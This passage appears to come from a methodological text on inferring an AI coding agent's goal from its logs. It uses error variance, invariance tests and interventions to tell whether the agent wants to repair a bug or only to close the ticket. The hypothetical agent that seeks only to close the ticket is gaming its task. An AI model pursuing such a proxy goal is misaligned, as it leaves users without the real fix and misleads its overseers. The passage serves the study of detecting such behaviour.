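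Clustered errors are another warning sign. If each of ten steps has an independent 10% chance of error, the number of errors per run has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.9. If 10% of runs are wrong at every step and the rest have no errors, the mean is still 1 but the variance is 9. The comparison should use repeated runs of one task, to rule out differences in task difficulty.

The inferred goal should also stay the same under changes that don't affect the agent's actual goal. When Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated or transposed their grids, or swapped the start and the exit, they found no significant change in the agent's performance. For the coding agent, the analyst could rename the invoice function, reword the bug report or change T. A different T may make the agent more or less reliable, but if the inferred goal switches from repairing to closing, the cause may be something other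 than the agent's goal, such as the number of ways to word an edit.

Changes that should matter are just as informative. For example, the analyst could let the agent close the ticket without touching any files. An agent that wants the bug repaired should still work on the code, while one that only wants to close the ticket has no reason to.

Finally, the analyst should repeat the inference with at least one error model in which mistakes persist. With even prior odds, the closing goal is more likely than not under all four models in the earlier table. With a 1% prior, its probability ranges from 0.08 to over 0.999 depending on the model, so the analyst can't determine the agent's goal from the ten-step log until they have measured how its mistakes persist.
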